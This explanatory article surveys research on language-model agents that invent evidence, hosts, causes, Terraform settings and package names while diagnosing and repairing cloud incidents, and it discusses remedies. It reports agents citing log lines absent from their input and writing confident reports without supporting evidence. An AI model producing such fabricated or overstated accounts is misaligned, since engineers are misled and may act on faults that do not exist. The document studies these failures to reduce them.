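# Hallucinated decisions in AI-run infrastructure and log analysis

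## How language models read logs and act on systems

Companies that run websites and cloud services now use language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, to work out why a system has failed and sometimes to repair it. The model reads logs, the records the system produces, then names a cause and proposes or runs a command. A *hallucinated decision* is a diagnosis or action based on something the model invented or has no evidence for, such as an error message that no program wrote or a server that does not exist. On a live system, such a decision can restart a healthy database or send engineers to the wrong machine while the real fault continues.

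### Telemetry and alerts

Engineers build programs to emit records as they run, called *telemetry*. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer* defines its three forms. A *log* is a timestamped text message from one component. The primer's example is a single line recording that a web server started to answer a request for its home page at 13:26:23. A *metric* is a number aggregated over time, such as an error rate or the load on a processor. A *trace* follows one request through every service that handles it. Loading a web page, for example, may involve a gateway, a backend service and a database, and the trace has an entry for each step.

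Logs are an obvious input for a language model because they are text, but they are hard to process. *LLM4Log* (Ma, Yang and Chen, 2026), a review of 145 papers on the subject, describes logs as a mixture of free prose, identifiers and code-like fragments, whose format changes as the software changes. The messages that matter most in an outage are often rare and surrounded by many routine ones. Roughly two thirds of the reviewed work concerned converting logs into a structured format or detecting anomalies in them. Research on finding causes began later and grew quickly, and wrong answers there have more serious consequences because somebody acts on them.

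Monitoring software turns telemetry into *alerts* by applying rules. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) used typical rules to prepare its experimental data. A metric raised an alert when it strayed more than three standard deviations from its mean. A log message raised one if the program had marked it as an error or if its type was rare. A statistical outlier detector checked traces for unusual response times and status codes. Such rules show where something looks unusual, but the fault may be elsewhere.

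### From symptom to repair

*CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) divides an incident into detection, triage (deciding how bad it is and which team should take it), diagnosis and mitigation. Diagnosis here means *root cause analysis*, which is finding the fault that started the incident, as distinct from the symptoms it produced. A fault in one service can cause symptoms in others because services depend on each other. When a database slows down, the service that calls it has to wait, the page that calls that service fails, and the most prominent alerts may come from the page. Engineers call this chain the *propagation path* and trace it on a *dependency graph*, a map of which services call, or run on, which others.

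AI systems tend to have more trouble identifying a faulty service when it is more steps away from the service that raised the alarm. In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran AI systems on 500 incidents in a test application. Claude Code, running on a Qwen model, identified the right service in 89.5% of cases at two steps and 57.1% at five. Accuracy also fell for most of the other setups, though it largely held for one running on the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6.

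*Remediation* is an action meant to end the incident. Common remediations are a restart, a rollback (returning to the previous version of the software) and a failover (moving work from one machine to a standby). The choice of action depends on the diagnosis, so a mistake in the diagnosis carries over into the action.

### The agent loop

The simplest way to use a model is to give it all the alerts at once and take its answer. Raw telemetry soon becomes too large for this, so something has to choose what the model reads. Gopal and Krishnan (2026), in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, extracted a single half-hour window from a standard dataset and got roughly 2 gigabytes, far more than a current model can take in.

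In many systems the model makes that choice itself, working as an *agent*. It writes some brief reasoning and then requests a tool call, such as a search of the checkout service's logs between 14:00 and 14:10. Ordinary software runs the search and adds the result to the model's input. The model reads the longer input, reasons again and requests another call, repeating this until it produces an answer. Researchers call this pattern ReAct, for reasoning and acting. The best performers in the study by Lu and colleagues repeated the loop about 45 to 54 times per incident. By then the input contains many query results and the model's own earlier guesses, and each new step builds on both.

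Agents of this kind already work on real incidents. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes one used by the team behind Amazon's coding tool Kiro. When an alarm fired at 2:33 on a Sunday morning because a model's responses were stalling halfway, the agent posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later. It narrowed the cause to a software bug or a problem with capacity scaling and left the next step to the engineer on call. The team gives the agent read-only access to its cloud accounts, and 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read data. *SuperDRI*, by Zhu, Cahoon and colleagues, presents Microsoft's troubleshooting agent for its cloud databases, which also queries telemetry through read-only commands.

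Other companies let the agent change a running system before any person has read its diagnosis. Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing Devin Oncall* that their company's agent handles thousands of production alerts a day and, at one customer, often fixes medium-severity problems before it pages an engineer. They are describing their own company's product at launch, so the success stories deserve some skepticism.

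### One incident, and where it can go wrong

The following incident is invented. An online shop runs a website (web), a payment service (checkout) and a database of orders (orders-db), which runs on a host named db-2.

- 14:01: a backup of db-2 starts.
- 14:02: an engineer deploys a new version of checkout, which cuts its connection pool from 50 to 5.
- 14:03: requests to checkout begin to time out, and an alert fires.

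A connection pool is the set of open database connections that a service keeps and assigns to incoming requests. With only five connections, a sixth simultaneous request has to wait, and under normal traffic the queue grows until requests time out. The deploy is the root cause, and the fix is to roll it back. The agent instead reports that the disk on "db-3" is full and proposes a failover. The shop has no host called db-3, and its telemetry shows no full disk.

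An answer like this can go wrong at several points, starting with the choice of what to read. *EviRCA* (2026) describes a line of systems in which the model decides which evidence to inspect and often writes the code to inspect it. Gopal and Krishnan found that one such agent often left files unexamined and tended to settle on the first anomaly it detected. In the shop, an agent that searches only the database logs will find the backup but miss the deploy.

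The model then has to diagnose the cause, and timing is a good clue. In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an engineer recounts asking Claude why about 44 software tests were no longer running. Claude found that they had disappeared when a feature flag (a switch for turning a function on or off) was turned on that morning. But timing can't distinguish between two changes a minute apart, such as the shop's backup at 14:01 and its deploy at 14:02. In the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic, says Claude is superhuman at observing logs and traces but still struggles to tell causation from correlation.

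Choosing the target is a separate step, and an agent can get it wrong even after reaching the right place. Lu and colleagues show a run in which the agent reached the faulty service around its 37th step, did not look at that service's metrics, went back to check the symptom, and named the service that the fault had only affected. The error in the shop is cruder, but a tired reader could easily miss it because a name like "db-3" fits the pattern of "db-2".

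The command's effect depends on the tool that receives it. If the failover tool needs a host name, it will reject "db-3" and the shop will lose a few minutes. If it accepts the service name, it will move orders-db off db-2 in the middle of a backup, cut the five connections that still work, and leave checkout with a pool of five on the new machine.

The last place where errors can occur is the written report, which can be faulty even when its conclusion is correct. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Lyu, 2026) tested eleven models on 754 cases. GPT-5 named the right root cause without collecting the evidence needed to confirm it in about a third of the cases on one test application and 29.4% on another. Somarouthu's team condenses closed tickets into an archive that its agent consults first in later investigations, so a false account that goes unnoticed could be used as evidence in those investigations.

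### Three meanings of "hallucination"

People use the word for at least three different failures in this field, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

*Fabricated evidence* is a log line, metric, alert or trace that the model cites but that is not in its input. Riddell and colleagues list it first among sixteen reasoning failures. The full disk on db-3 is an example. Fabricated evidence is the easiest of the three to catch, because someone can look for the record and find that it isn't there.

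A model can also *attach an unsupported cause to a real observation*. Suppose the shop's agent had written that the backup of db-2 caused the timeouts. A lookup would confirm that the host exists and that the backup happened at the stated time, but the agent would have no evidence that the backup caused the timeouts. Riddell and colleagues call this spurious causal attribution, meaning a causal claim that neither the alerts nor the map of the system supports.

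*Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) defines a *hallucinated action* as one that does not reduce the expected time left to finish a task, such as resolving an incident, given everything done so far. The expected times before and after the action both assume that every later action is the best one available, so a sound action is not classed as hallucinated because of later mistakes.

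Hammar and colleagues wrote the definition for recovery from cyberattacks, where security teams work through phases of detection, analysis and response, as Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani (2025) set out in *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers*. One of their examples is an attempt to patch a vulnerability that does not exist, which leaves the remaining time where it was. Another is shutting down a component unrelated to the incident, which lengthens it because somebody must undo the damage. Nothing in the definition is specific to security, and it covers any step that a model can put into words, from a shell command or a changed setting to a request for an engineer to carry out. (The same paper has a method for withholding an action when the model's candidate actions disagree about their likely effect.)

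The experiments measure time by counting actions, and the same measure applies to the shop. At 14:05 the best plan has two steps left: roll back the deploy and confirm that the timeouts have stopped. A rollback leaves one step. A rejected failover of db-3 still leaves two, and a failover that goes through during the backup leaves more than two, because the backup then needs attention as well.

This definition depends only on an action's effects, not on the model's reasons for taking it. If an agent believed the fabricated evidence of a full disk on db-3 but also rolled back every recent deploy as a precaution, the rollback would still count as a useful action. The reverse also happens, when a model reads everything correctly but picks a command that does nothing.

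### Honest mistakes

A careful engineer with incomplete data will sometimes be wrong, and it would be odd to call that hallucination. To separate such errors from faulty reasoning, Gopal and Krishnan gave a second agent the correct answer to each failed case and had it work backwards through the data. They labelled the failure a *reasoning gap* if the agent found the necessary signal, and *data ambiguity* if no source it could reach contained that signal. They concede that the test is harsh. An agent that already knows the answer can assemble evidence that nobody would have picked out beforehand, so some excusable errors are labelled reasoning gaps.

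Fabricated evidence is the clearest case. An engineer misled by a faulty disk sensor reports a reading that the sensor produced, but no sensor produced the reading that the model reported from db-3. A model may guess because data is missing, but its guess is still not an observation.

Whether an unsupported cause counts as a hallucination depends on what information the agent had. If the deployment record had not reached the agent by 14:04, the backup would be the only known change, and the agent could fairly call it the leading suspect but not the established cause. If the agent could also see the deployment, it would need to give a reason for even suspecting the backup.

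The formal definition judges an action by its effect on the time remaining until recovery, regardless of whether the evidence supported it. Patching a vulnerability that does not exist therefore counts as hallucinated even if a reputable scanner had just reported it. That is reasonable for someone who wants the shop back online, but anyone who wants to know whether the model failed must also check whether the evidence it had at the time supported the action.

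### Five answers

Engineers and researchers have proposed five main answers to the problem. The first is to give the model better evidence, which for the shop's agent would include the 14:02 deploy and an accurate list of hosts. The second is to check each claim against the system before accepting it. A single lookup would expose the error about db-3. The third is to have the agent abstain when its evidence is thin or its answers conflict, and then gather more data or hand over to a person. The fourth is to limit the agent's permissions, which is meant to stop a wrong diagnosis from causing a bad failover, or at least to make the failover reversible. The fifth is to use stronger models. Rachleff and colleagues argue that some of the special machinery built around earlier models now hinders newer ones.

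## What models invent, and why

Riddell and colleagues made the most detailed count of what models invent during a diagnosis. They had six open models (which anyone can download and run) diagnose 300 known faults in two test applications, and collected 48,000 diagnoses. Other researchers have counted the options, settings and package names that models make up when they write commands and configuration files.

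### 48,000 diagnoses

The smaller application, MicroSS, has 24 components, five fault types and ten possible fault locations. Online Boutique, a demonstration web shop, has 60 components, 15 fault types and 56 possible fault locations. Each run involved a single fault and started from a prepared list of alerts, so the models did not have to search gigabytes of raw telemetry or separate two simultaneous incidents. For each fault, a model had to return three ranked hypotheses, each with a faulty component, a fault type, a propagation path and a justification.

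The researchers compared three ways for the model to work. In the simplest, the model received the alerts and the whole dependency graph and answered in one pass. In the ReAct version, it received the alerts but had to look up the graph through six small tools. In the plan-and-execute version, it wrote a plan, worked through the steps, and revised the plan as results came in.

Qwen 3 32B did best at naming both the right component and the right fault type among its three hypotheses. It scored 0.36 on MicroSS and 0.09 on Online Boutique, where three random guesses would score 0.06 and 0.004. The alerts were therefore of some use to the model, but it was still wrong most of the time on both applications. Working as an agent did not improve the MicroSS result, since the one-pass version scored 0.36 and the ReAct version 0.35.

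All six models were small or old by late 2026. The largest, Command R+, dates from 2024, and the most accurate has only 32 billion parameters. The researchers chose open models because companies may want to keep their telemetry in-house, so the scores reflect how a modest model performs on a company's own hardware and are a poor guide to how often a current frontier model errs. Newer models probably still make the same kinds of error, even if their error rates differ. In Lyu's tests, GPT-5, a much stronger model, also named causes without the evidence to confirm them.

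### How often the evidence was invented

To find out how the models reached their answers, Riddell and colleagues used GPT-5 as an *LLM judge*, a language model that grades another model's output. It read 3,073 transcripts and marked which of the sixteen reasoning failures each contained. To check for fabricated evidence, they told it to search the alerts up to three times for each record the model cited and to accept a close match. Two people then reviewed 30 of the judged transcripts, and the team reports an agreement score of 0.92, where 1 is perfect. That score is reassuring for the common failures, but a sample of 30 is too small to check the rare ones well.

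Besides fabricated evidence and spurious causes, four of the sixteen matter most here:

- *Confused provenance* means blaming the component that reported a symptom. If the shop's website logs an error from checkout and the agent names the website as the root cause, it has made this mistake.
- An *unjustified instance* is a claim more specific than the evidence allows. Suppose checkout ran as two identical copies and both were timing out. An agent that blamed the second copy would need some record that set it apart from the first.
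- *Evidential insufficiency* means that the cited records are real but too weak for the claim.
- *Simulation* means treating an assumed tool result as a real one. The agent writes that it cannot run the disk check, supposes that the disk is full, and later cites the full disk as an observation.

*Grounded or Guessing?* (Riddell, 2026), the lead author's thesis, reports fabricated evidence in about half of the one-pass transcripts and a slightly smaller share of the others.

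| Share of transcripts with the failure | One pass | ReAct | Plan-and-execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated evidence | 51.8% | 44.1% | 45.1% |
| Spurious causal attribution | 83.9% | 72.5% | 60.2% |
| Evidential insufficiency | 85.3% | 85.1% | 69.8% |
| Unjustified instance | 37.7% | 29.4% | 24.3% |
| Confused provenance | 13.5% | 15.4% | 14.2% |
| Assumed tool result treated as real | 0.0% | 7.1% | 5.6% |

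A transcript counts if any of its three hypotheses contains the failure, so 51.8% does not mean that half of all hypotheses cited imaginary records. The judge was instructed to stop checking a hypothesis for the other evidence failures once it found fabricated evidence there, so the true rates for spurious causes and weak evidence are probably higher than the table shows. The lower rates for plan-and-execute are also less encouraging than they look, because the two smallest models hit step limits or planning errors in 87.3% and 77.3% of those runs, and a run that breaks down may leave no hypothesis to assess.

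Fabricated evidence was common, but it was not the best predictor of a wrong answer. Four other failures were:

- fixing on one suspect early and ignoring alternatives (anchoring)
- repeating the same plan without progress
- picking evidence arbitrarily, for example by examining a quiet component while a noisier one waits
- keeping a belief after a tool result has contradicted it

When one of these was present, a correct answer was at least 45% less likely, a drop of at least 15 percentage points. This is a correlation, and hard cases may cause both the bad reasoning and the wrong answer. Still, it suggests that a tool that catches every invented log line would make an agent's reports more trustworthy without necessarily making its diagnoses much more accurate.

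Transcripts with either of two failures, confused provenance or weak evidence, were more likely to contain the right answer because of how they were scored. A transcript counted as correct if any of its three hypotheses was right, and as flawed if any was flawed. A model with one sound hypothesis still had to supply two more, and Riddell and colleagues noticed that models often "reach" for these. The first hypothesis was then correct, while the weak evidence was in the second or third.

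Assumed tool results were associated with more correct answers in ReAct runs but far fewer in plan-and-execute runs. However, 68.6% of the plan-and-execute runs that contained them also ended in an execution error, compared with 7.4% of the ReAct runs. These errors may account for much of the difference.

### Invented commands

An agent that acts on a system can also make up parts of a command. The best breakdown of these errors is for Terraform, a tool that creates and changes cloud resources from a text file. An engineer or a model writes the file, and Terraform checks it against a fixed list of the resource types and settings that the cloud provider supports.

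Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues (2025), in *IaC Generation with LLMs*, had GPT-4o write Terraform files for 458 tasks on Amazon's cloud. Terraform's technical checks rejected 288 of the files (62.9%) and reported 774 errors. In 474 of these errors, the file used a setting, a block of settings or a resource type that Terraform did not recognise. To test whether GPT-4o had learned an older version of Terraform, the team searched the Amazon plug-in's changelog from 2017 to 2025 for notices that the rejected items had been withdrawn, and found them for only 19 of the 474. The model had apparently made up the other 455, more than half of all the errors.

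The search rule was broad because it classed an item as invented whenever the changelog had no deprecation notice for it on that resource. It therefore counted settings that are valid on one resource but that the model attached to another. This mistake is milder than making up a setting that doesn't exist on any resource, though Terraform rejects both.

*Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz, 2026) tested models newer than GPT-4o on 17 tasks from the same benchmark. Terraform's validation step accepted 85.3% of the files from GPT-5.4, 80.4% from Claude Opus and 78.6% from Gemini 2.5 Pro. At most 15% to 21% of the files, depending on the model, failed because of something invented, since validation also rejects files for other mistakes. The improvement over GPT-4o is hard to measure because the 17 tasks cover only three families of Amazon services and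 half of the prompts included a worked example.

Some files fail because the model left something out rather than invented it. After validating a file, Terraform can produce a plan of the changes it would make. Across the seven models that Vargas and colleagues tested, 413 valid files failed at this step, 346 of them because the model had declared a variable without giving it a value. A remedy aimed at hallucination would not help much with these omissions.

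The evidence for shell commands is weaker. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2025) describes an agent that attacks test networks to find their weaknesses, and 35.9% of its commands were invalid. Some contained options that do not exist, such as one meant to make a tool use a particular network card. Others lacked a required option or had errors in complicated syntax. The 35.9% includes all of these errors, so the share with an invented option is smaller by an unknown amount.

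The data on package names are much better. Packages are ready-made software that programs rely on, and a command such as "pip install" fetches them from a public registry. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, checked every package name in 199,840 answers to programming questions from five recent models against the live registries for Python and JavaScript. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the mentions were of packages that did not exist at the time. In 2024 the average had been 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The open model in the new test, DeepSeek V3.2, did about as well as the commercial models, but the best model of 2026 was no better than the best of 2024. The questions covered general programming, so the rate may be higher or lower for an agent repairing a server.

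Small models do much worse. Haque, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Secure or Suspect?*, had Qwen models write commands that install packages for the Go language. On questions from the programming site Stack Overflow, the model with 7 billion parameters invented 34.0% of its packages and the one with half a billion invented 40.6%. They also tested quantization, which stores a model's parameters at lower precision so that it fits on cheaper hardware. On another set of tasks, reducing the smallest model to 4 bits per parameter raised its rate from 53.6% to 98.8%, but the same reduction improved the 7-billion model's results on the Stack Overflow questions. A company that compresses a small model to run it in-house should check how compression affects the commands it writes.

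Most invented commands fail harmlessly. Terraform rejects an unknown setting before it changes anything, and a shell tool normally stops at an unknown option. Package names are more dangerous because anyone can register an unused one. An attacker who learns which names models tend to invent can publish malware under them, a tactic called *slopsquatting*. Churilov found 104 names that all five models invented, so one malicious package could infect users of several companies' models. People registered about 1% of the invented names within six months. At least 23 names that the models suggested had previously hosted malware, which the registries had removed.

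### Missing information

Models sometimes invent things because they lack the record or fact they need. Riddell and colleagues tested the effect of missing telemetry by withholding one kind of alert at a time. Without metrics, most models' accuracy at locating the fault fell by 0.07 to 0.15. Without logs, accuracy at identifying the type of fault fell by as much as 0.13. This makes sense, since a metric shows which machine is under strain and a log message often describes what went wrong.

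Removing traces, by contrast, usually improved the results and raised the share of valid propagation paths by as much as 0.28. The trace alerts were numerous and noisy, and the models concentrated on which service called which while neglecting other links, such as which host a service ran on. The team measured accuracy and did not count inventions, so the results show that missing records lead to worse diagnoses, but not whether models then cite more imaginary records.

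Data can also go missing before the model starts. To fit the alerts into the models' input, the researchers kept only the first occurrence of each frequent log message from a component. In the shop, an agent with such a summary would see one timeout from checkout at 14:03 and not the hundreds that followed. If it reported that the timeouts had continued for ten minutes, it would be fabricating evidence even though the claim was true.

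When a model invents a command, the information it lacks is usually technical documentation. Nekrasov and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o learned Terraform mostly from public examples, in which engineers give their own modules settings that the official version lacks. A model trained on many such examples may produce a plausible setting that does not exist. In their next experiment, they supplied the relevant documentation with each task, and the share of files that passed the technical checks rose from 37.1% to as much as 75.3%, which supports this explanation.

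### Skipped lookups

Sometimes a model makes up connections that it could have looked up. In the ReAct runs of Riddell and colleagues, the small Qwen 3 4B used its tools to explore the dependency graph in only 23.4% of cases, while the other models did so in about 94.5% on average. On MicroSS, just 2% of Qwen's ReAct runs contained a valid propagation path among the three hypotheses, compared with 24% in the one-pass version, where the graph was already in the input.

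Its final answers hardly suffered. In those same ReAct runs it named the right component and fault type 29% of the time, compared with 34% in one pass. A score based only on the final answer would therefore miss most of the problem. An engineer who used the report to follow the fault through the system would be checking links between services that have none. (In the run that Lu and colleagues describe, a skipped lookup did cost the agent the correct diagnosis.)

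### Formats that require an answer

The prompt in this experiment asked for exactly three hypotheses, and a model could not give fewer or reply that the alerts were inconclusive. Since each run had only one fault, at least two of any three different hypotheses had to be wrong, but the model still had to justify all three from the alerts and draw a path for each. It is hard to write a convincing justification for a fault that did not happen without stretching the evidence or adding to it. This format probably caused some of the fabricated evidence in the table, although the study has no comparison run in which models could stop at one hypothesis.

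The same pressure exists outside experiments. An incident form may require a root cause, and a failover tool may require a host name. If the shop's agent has not looked up which host runs orders-db, it still has to enter a host name, such as "db-3", to use the tool.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the usual way of testing models has a similar effect on a larger scale. In their account, a model that learns from text will make some errors anyway, because some facts, such as the number of database hosts in a particular shop, follow no pattern it could learn. Later training could teach the model to admit when it does not know, but most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule guessing never lowers the score, so developers who train and choose models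 for high scores end up with models that guess.

A small example shows the size of the incentive. Suppose an agent faces 100 incidents, and in each of them five causes look equally likely. If it always picks one, it has a 20% chance of being right each time:

- Expected score for guessing: 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2 points per incident.
- Score for "I don't know": 0 points.

After 100 incidents the guesser has about 20 points and the cautious agent has none, so the guesser ranks higher even though it has sent engineers after the wrong cause about 80 times. If a wrong answer instead loses one point, guessing scores an average of 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6 per incident, which is worse than the zero for "I don't know". At 20% confidence, the two score the same when a wrong answer loses a quarter of a point, and the cautious agent scores higher with any larger penalty.

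Riddell and colleagues use the kind of scoring that Kalai and colleagues criticise because it rewards guessing. A model gets full credit if the right answer is among its three hypotheses and loses nothing for the wrong ones. MicroSS has five fault types, so naming any three at random scores 0.60 on average on type alone. Qwen 3 32B, the best model overall, scored 0.51 on that measure in the one-pass version, below chance but well above the zero it would have received for declining to answer.

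The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. In Churilov's test, GPT-5.4-mini had the highest share of invented names among the packages it mentioned, at 5.0%. But only 2.2% of all its responses contained an invented package, the lowest rate of the five models. It declined to answer or returned no usable code for 31.5% of the questions, and the second measure counts these as responses without invented packages, while the first leaves them out. Neither measure shows how many of those questions it could have answered correctly, which also matters when choosing a model.

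The argument about grading is persuasive as an account of incentives, but neither of these experiments tests whether grading caused the inventions they counted. The argument also explains guessed answers better than fabricated evidence, because an agent could guess the cause and say it was guessing. Scoring only the final answer may help explain the fabricated evidence. If a test checks only the component and the fault type, a correct guess gets full marks even if the log line cited to support it is invented.

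## Giving the model better evidence

The shop's agent had to enter a host name to use the failover tool, but nobody had given it a list of hosts. An obvious fix is to provide one.

### The case for missing information

The strongest argument for this approach is that training could not have taught the model which hosts a company owns, because those names are private and arbitrary and may change every week. To name a host, the model must either read the name somewhere or guess. If such guesses explain most hallucinations, engineers should spend more time on what the model reads than on the model itself.

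In some studies, models did better when the prompt included more relevant information. Nekrasov and colleagues doubled the share of valid Terraform files by adding documentation to their prompts. Chen, Xie and colleagues tested RCACopilot, a system for Microsoft's email service, in *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents* (2023). GPT-4 scored 0.026 out of 1 at naming the category of root cause from a summary of the incident alone. It scored 0.766 when the prompt included five similar past incidents, each with the category engineers had given it.

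That jump probably overstates the benefit, because part of it came from showing the model the team's vocabulary. The categories were Microsoft's own labels, such as "HubPortExhaustion", and GPT-4 apparently had no way to learn them without past incidents. When a full disk caused crashes, RCACopilot called the incident an "I/O Bottleneck" and the engineers later called it "DiskFull", which a strict comparison of labels would count as an error.

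In about half of the one-pass transcripts that Riddell and colleagues collected, the models cited invented records even though their input included every alert and the whole dependency graph, so missing information can't explain every invention. Better evidence should prevent some inventions but not others, depending on the kind of evidence.

### Log templates

A log parser shortens logs by splitting each line into a *template*, the fixed words that a programmer wrote, and the values that change from line to line. Drain is a widely used parser that does this as the lines arrive. Suppose the shop's checkout service writes three lines:

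- Timeout waiting for connection to orders-db after 3000 ms
- Timeout waiting for connection to orders-db after 3012 ms
- Connection pool resized from 50 to 5

Drain handles them as follows:

1. It counts the words. The first two lines have nine and the third has seven, so the third goes to a different branch of Drain's search tree.
2. Within a branch, it uses the opening words to find a short list of existing groups. The first line finds none and starts a group. The second begins with the same words and arrives at that group.
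3. It compares the second line with the group's template, position by position. Eight of nine words match, a similarity of 8/9, or 0.89. This is above a typical threshold of 0.5, so the line joins the group.
4. It replaces the word that differs with a wildcard. The template becomes "Timeout waiting for connection to orders-db after <*> ms", and the parser can keep 3000 and 3012 as its values.

The third line starts its own group. Its numbers stay in the template until another resize shows that they vary.

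Ten minutes later, the model can read one template with a count, a first and last time, and a range of waits instead of hundreds of near-identical lines, so it no longer has to make up how long the timeouts lasted. But a team that discards the values to save space would eventually lose the 50 and the 5, which are the best clue in the log. Ma and colleagues describe the boundary between template and value as ambiguous. A parser may also file one event under two templates after an update changes the event's wording.

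Chen and colleagues instead had the model summarise the evidence in 120 to 140 words before diagnosing, which raised the score from 0.689 to 0.766. Unlike a parser, the model can add something to its summary that was never in the logs.

Neither method helps with causes. A perfect list of templates would include both the backup and the resized pool.

### Past incidents and runbooks

*Retrieval* means searching a collection of documents for the most relevant ones and pasting them into the prompt. In operations, the documents are usually reports of past incidents and *runbooks*, which are written procedures for known faults. Most systems first turn each document into an *embedding*, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When a new incident arrives, the software embeds its description and fetches the documents with the most similar embeddings.

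Chen and colleagues also took age into account. They ranked past incidents by

similarity = 1 / (1 + d) × e^(−0.3 t),

where d is the distance between the two embeddings and t is the time between the incidents. If t is in days, an incident from ten days ago keeps only about 5% of its weight. The team had reason to favour recent ones: among a year's 653 incidents, 93.8% of those that recurred did so within 20 days. About a quarter had a new kind of cause, so the prompt also offered "Unseen incident" as an answer.

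A poor match can remove most of the benefit. When the team replaced its embedding model, trained on the company's own incidents, with a general one from OpenAI, the score fell from 0.766 to 0.257.

Retrieval also helps with the simpler task of deciding whether a few log lines show a fault. Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026), in *TriCalRAG*, gave models five lines at a time from four public datasets, with equal numbers of normal and faulty samples. Without examples, Mistral Small reported a fault in 98.7% to 100% of the samples from three datasets. With two fixed examples, it and a Qwen model reported too few faults on some datasets, in as few as 1.6% of samples. With three labelled incidents chosen to resemble each sample, the share of samples reported as faulty fell within a reasonable range for seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. The models also had to write a root cause,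 but the study did not grade it, so the results don't show whether retrieval reduced invented causes.

### CloudIR-Bench

CloudIR-Bench, released in October 2026, tests whether past incidents help a model find causes. Tran and colleagues collected 950 public incident reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian. They removed sentences that gave away the cause or the fix, then asked eight models to supply both from the title and a short summary. For two of the models they also ran a version with five similar past incidents in the prompt. GPT-4.1's scores for root causes, each out of 100, barely moved:

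| Reports | BLEU-4, without → with past incidents | METEOR | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | 2.25 → 2.40 | 19.19 → 20.93 | 81.66 → 82.42 |
| Google Cloud | 1.93 → 0 | 19.74 → 17.42 | 81.02 → 81.08 |
| GitHub | 0.76 → 0 | 17.59 → 15.69 | 79.81 → 80.86 |

BLEU-4 and METEOR measure how many words or phrases an answer shares with the engineers' own account. BERTScore uses a language model to compare meanings, and its values bunch together, so even the weakest model scored about 77 to 79. Word overlap fell on Google Cloud and GitHub. The scores with past incidents cover only the 30% of reports held back for testing, while the other scores seem to cover all the reports, so small differences may reflect which incidents were included. Past incidents helped more with proposed fixes, where BERTScore rose by 2.0 to 3.4 points.

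None of these measures shows whether an answer is right. On July 18, 2022, Google's customers could not attach files to support cases for five and a half hours. The cause was a configuration change in a load balancer, the software that spreads requests across servers. The model's answer described a failure in the file upload function, "likely due to an issue with the backend service, API, or database". This answer scored well because it repeated words such as "file upload" and "users" from the description of the symptom, but it was almost useless to an engineer.

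The input contained no telemetry and no record of recent changes, so even a careful reader could not have named the load balancer from it. The model could have said that it didn't know. An archive of old incidents might have suggested that configuration changes often cause outages, but only the record of that day's changes could have identified the one that caused this outage.

Tran and colleagues checked 375 root causes from three models by hand and judged 99 (26.4%) correct and only seven precise. Of the 276 wrong answers, 84 contained invented facts, and the model declined to name a cause in 16. Two of the three models ran only without retrieved past incidents, so the check can't show whether retrieval produces more correct causes.

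### When a similar incident misleads

An experiment on live systems gives a clearer answer, and it is unfavourable to simple retrieval. Li, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications*, gave Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stream of 200 incidents in four test applications. They replayed the same stream with different kinds of memory:

| What the agent could consult | Correct diagnoses |
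|---|---|
| Nothing from earlier incidents | 72.3% |
| Five past incidents, chosen by embedding | 65.3% |
| All past incidents, searched by the agent itself | 43.4% |
| Playbooks, chosen by detectors | 75.3% |

Embedding search found incidents with similar symptoms but often different causes. The agent that searched the archive on its own did much worse. Once an old incident looked relevant, the agent tended to pursue that incident's cause even when later evidence pointed to a different one. In the shop, if last month's timeouts came from a full disk, an agent that retrieved that report might blame the disk again.

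The reply is that the raw history caused the problem and that a better form of memory avoids it. After each repair, the system built by Li and colleagues writes a *playbook*, diagnostic and repair instructions with placeholders instead of service names, so an old host name can't carry over into a new diagnosis. It also writes a *detector*, a small program that checks the live system for a condition, such as a service that refers to a missing configuration file, and suggests playbooks when it finds one. On 30 faults unlike any in memory, a search by embedding suggested irrelevant playbooks every time, because it always returned its five nearest matches. The detectors suggested irrelevant playbooks in nine cases, and the agent discarded them.

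This reply is good on safety but weaker on accuracy. A gain of three percentage points over 200 incidents could be due to chance. On a separate set of 30 recurring faults, the agent diagnosed 66.7% with playbooks and 70% without them. The clear benefit was speed, as the median time to resolve those faults fell from 584 to 282 seconds.

Tran, Jaumard and colleagues (2026) also distil their records before using them. In *LLM-Augmented Knowledge Base Construction For Root Cause Analysis*, a model reads resolved support tickets from a telecoms network and reduces them to rules that link an anomaly and the affected product to a cause and a solution.

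### Live queries

A live query is a tool call that fetches the current state of the system. The shop's agent could list the hosts, which would show that db-3, the host it invented, doesn't exist. It could then list the changes since 14:00, which would show the cause it missed, the new version of checkout with its smaller pool.

Unlike a single retrieval, querying also lets an agent test a guess. *TSGuard* (2025) criticises systems that skip this step and go straight from a description to a cause. In its example, GPT-4o wrongly named broken hardware as the most likely cause of an error about a network device that would not open. The model also suggested a command that would check the device, but a one-step system gives its diagnosis before anyone runs the command.

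The agent still has to choose the right query and interpret what comes back. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes a system in which a sandbox silently blocked diagnostic commands for weeks. The commands returned nothing, and the software recorded the blank results as normal. In tests by Dalal, Sara and colleagues (2026), in *Causely*, an agent made the opposite mistake. It tried to check a connection, but the command-line program it needed was not available. It took the failed check as proof that the checkout service was down and built an account of a wider outage on that conclusion.

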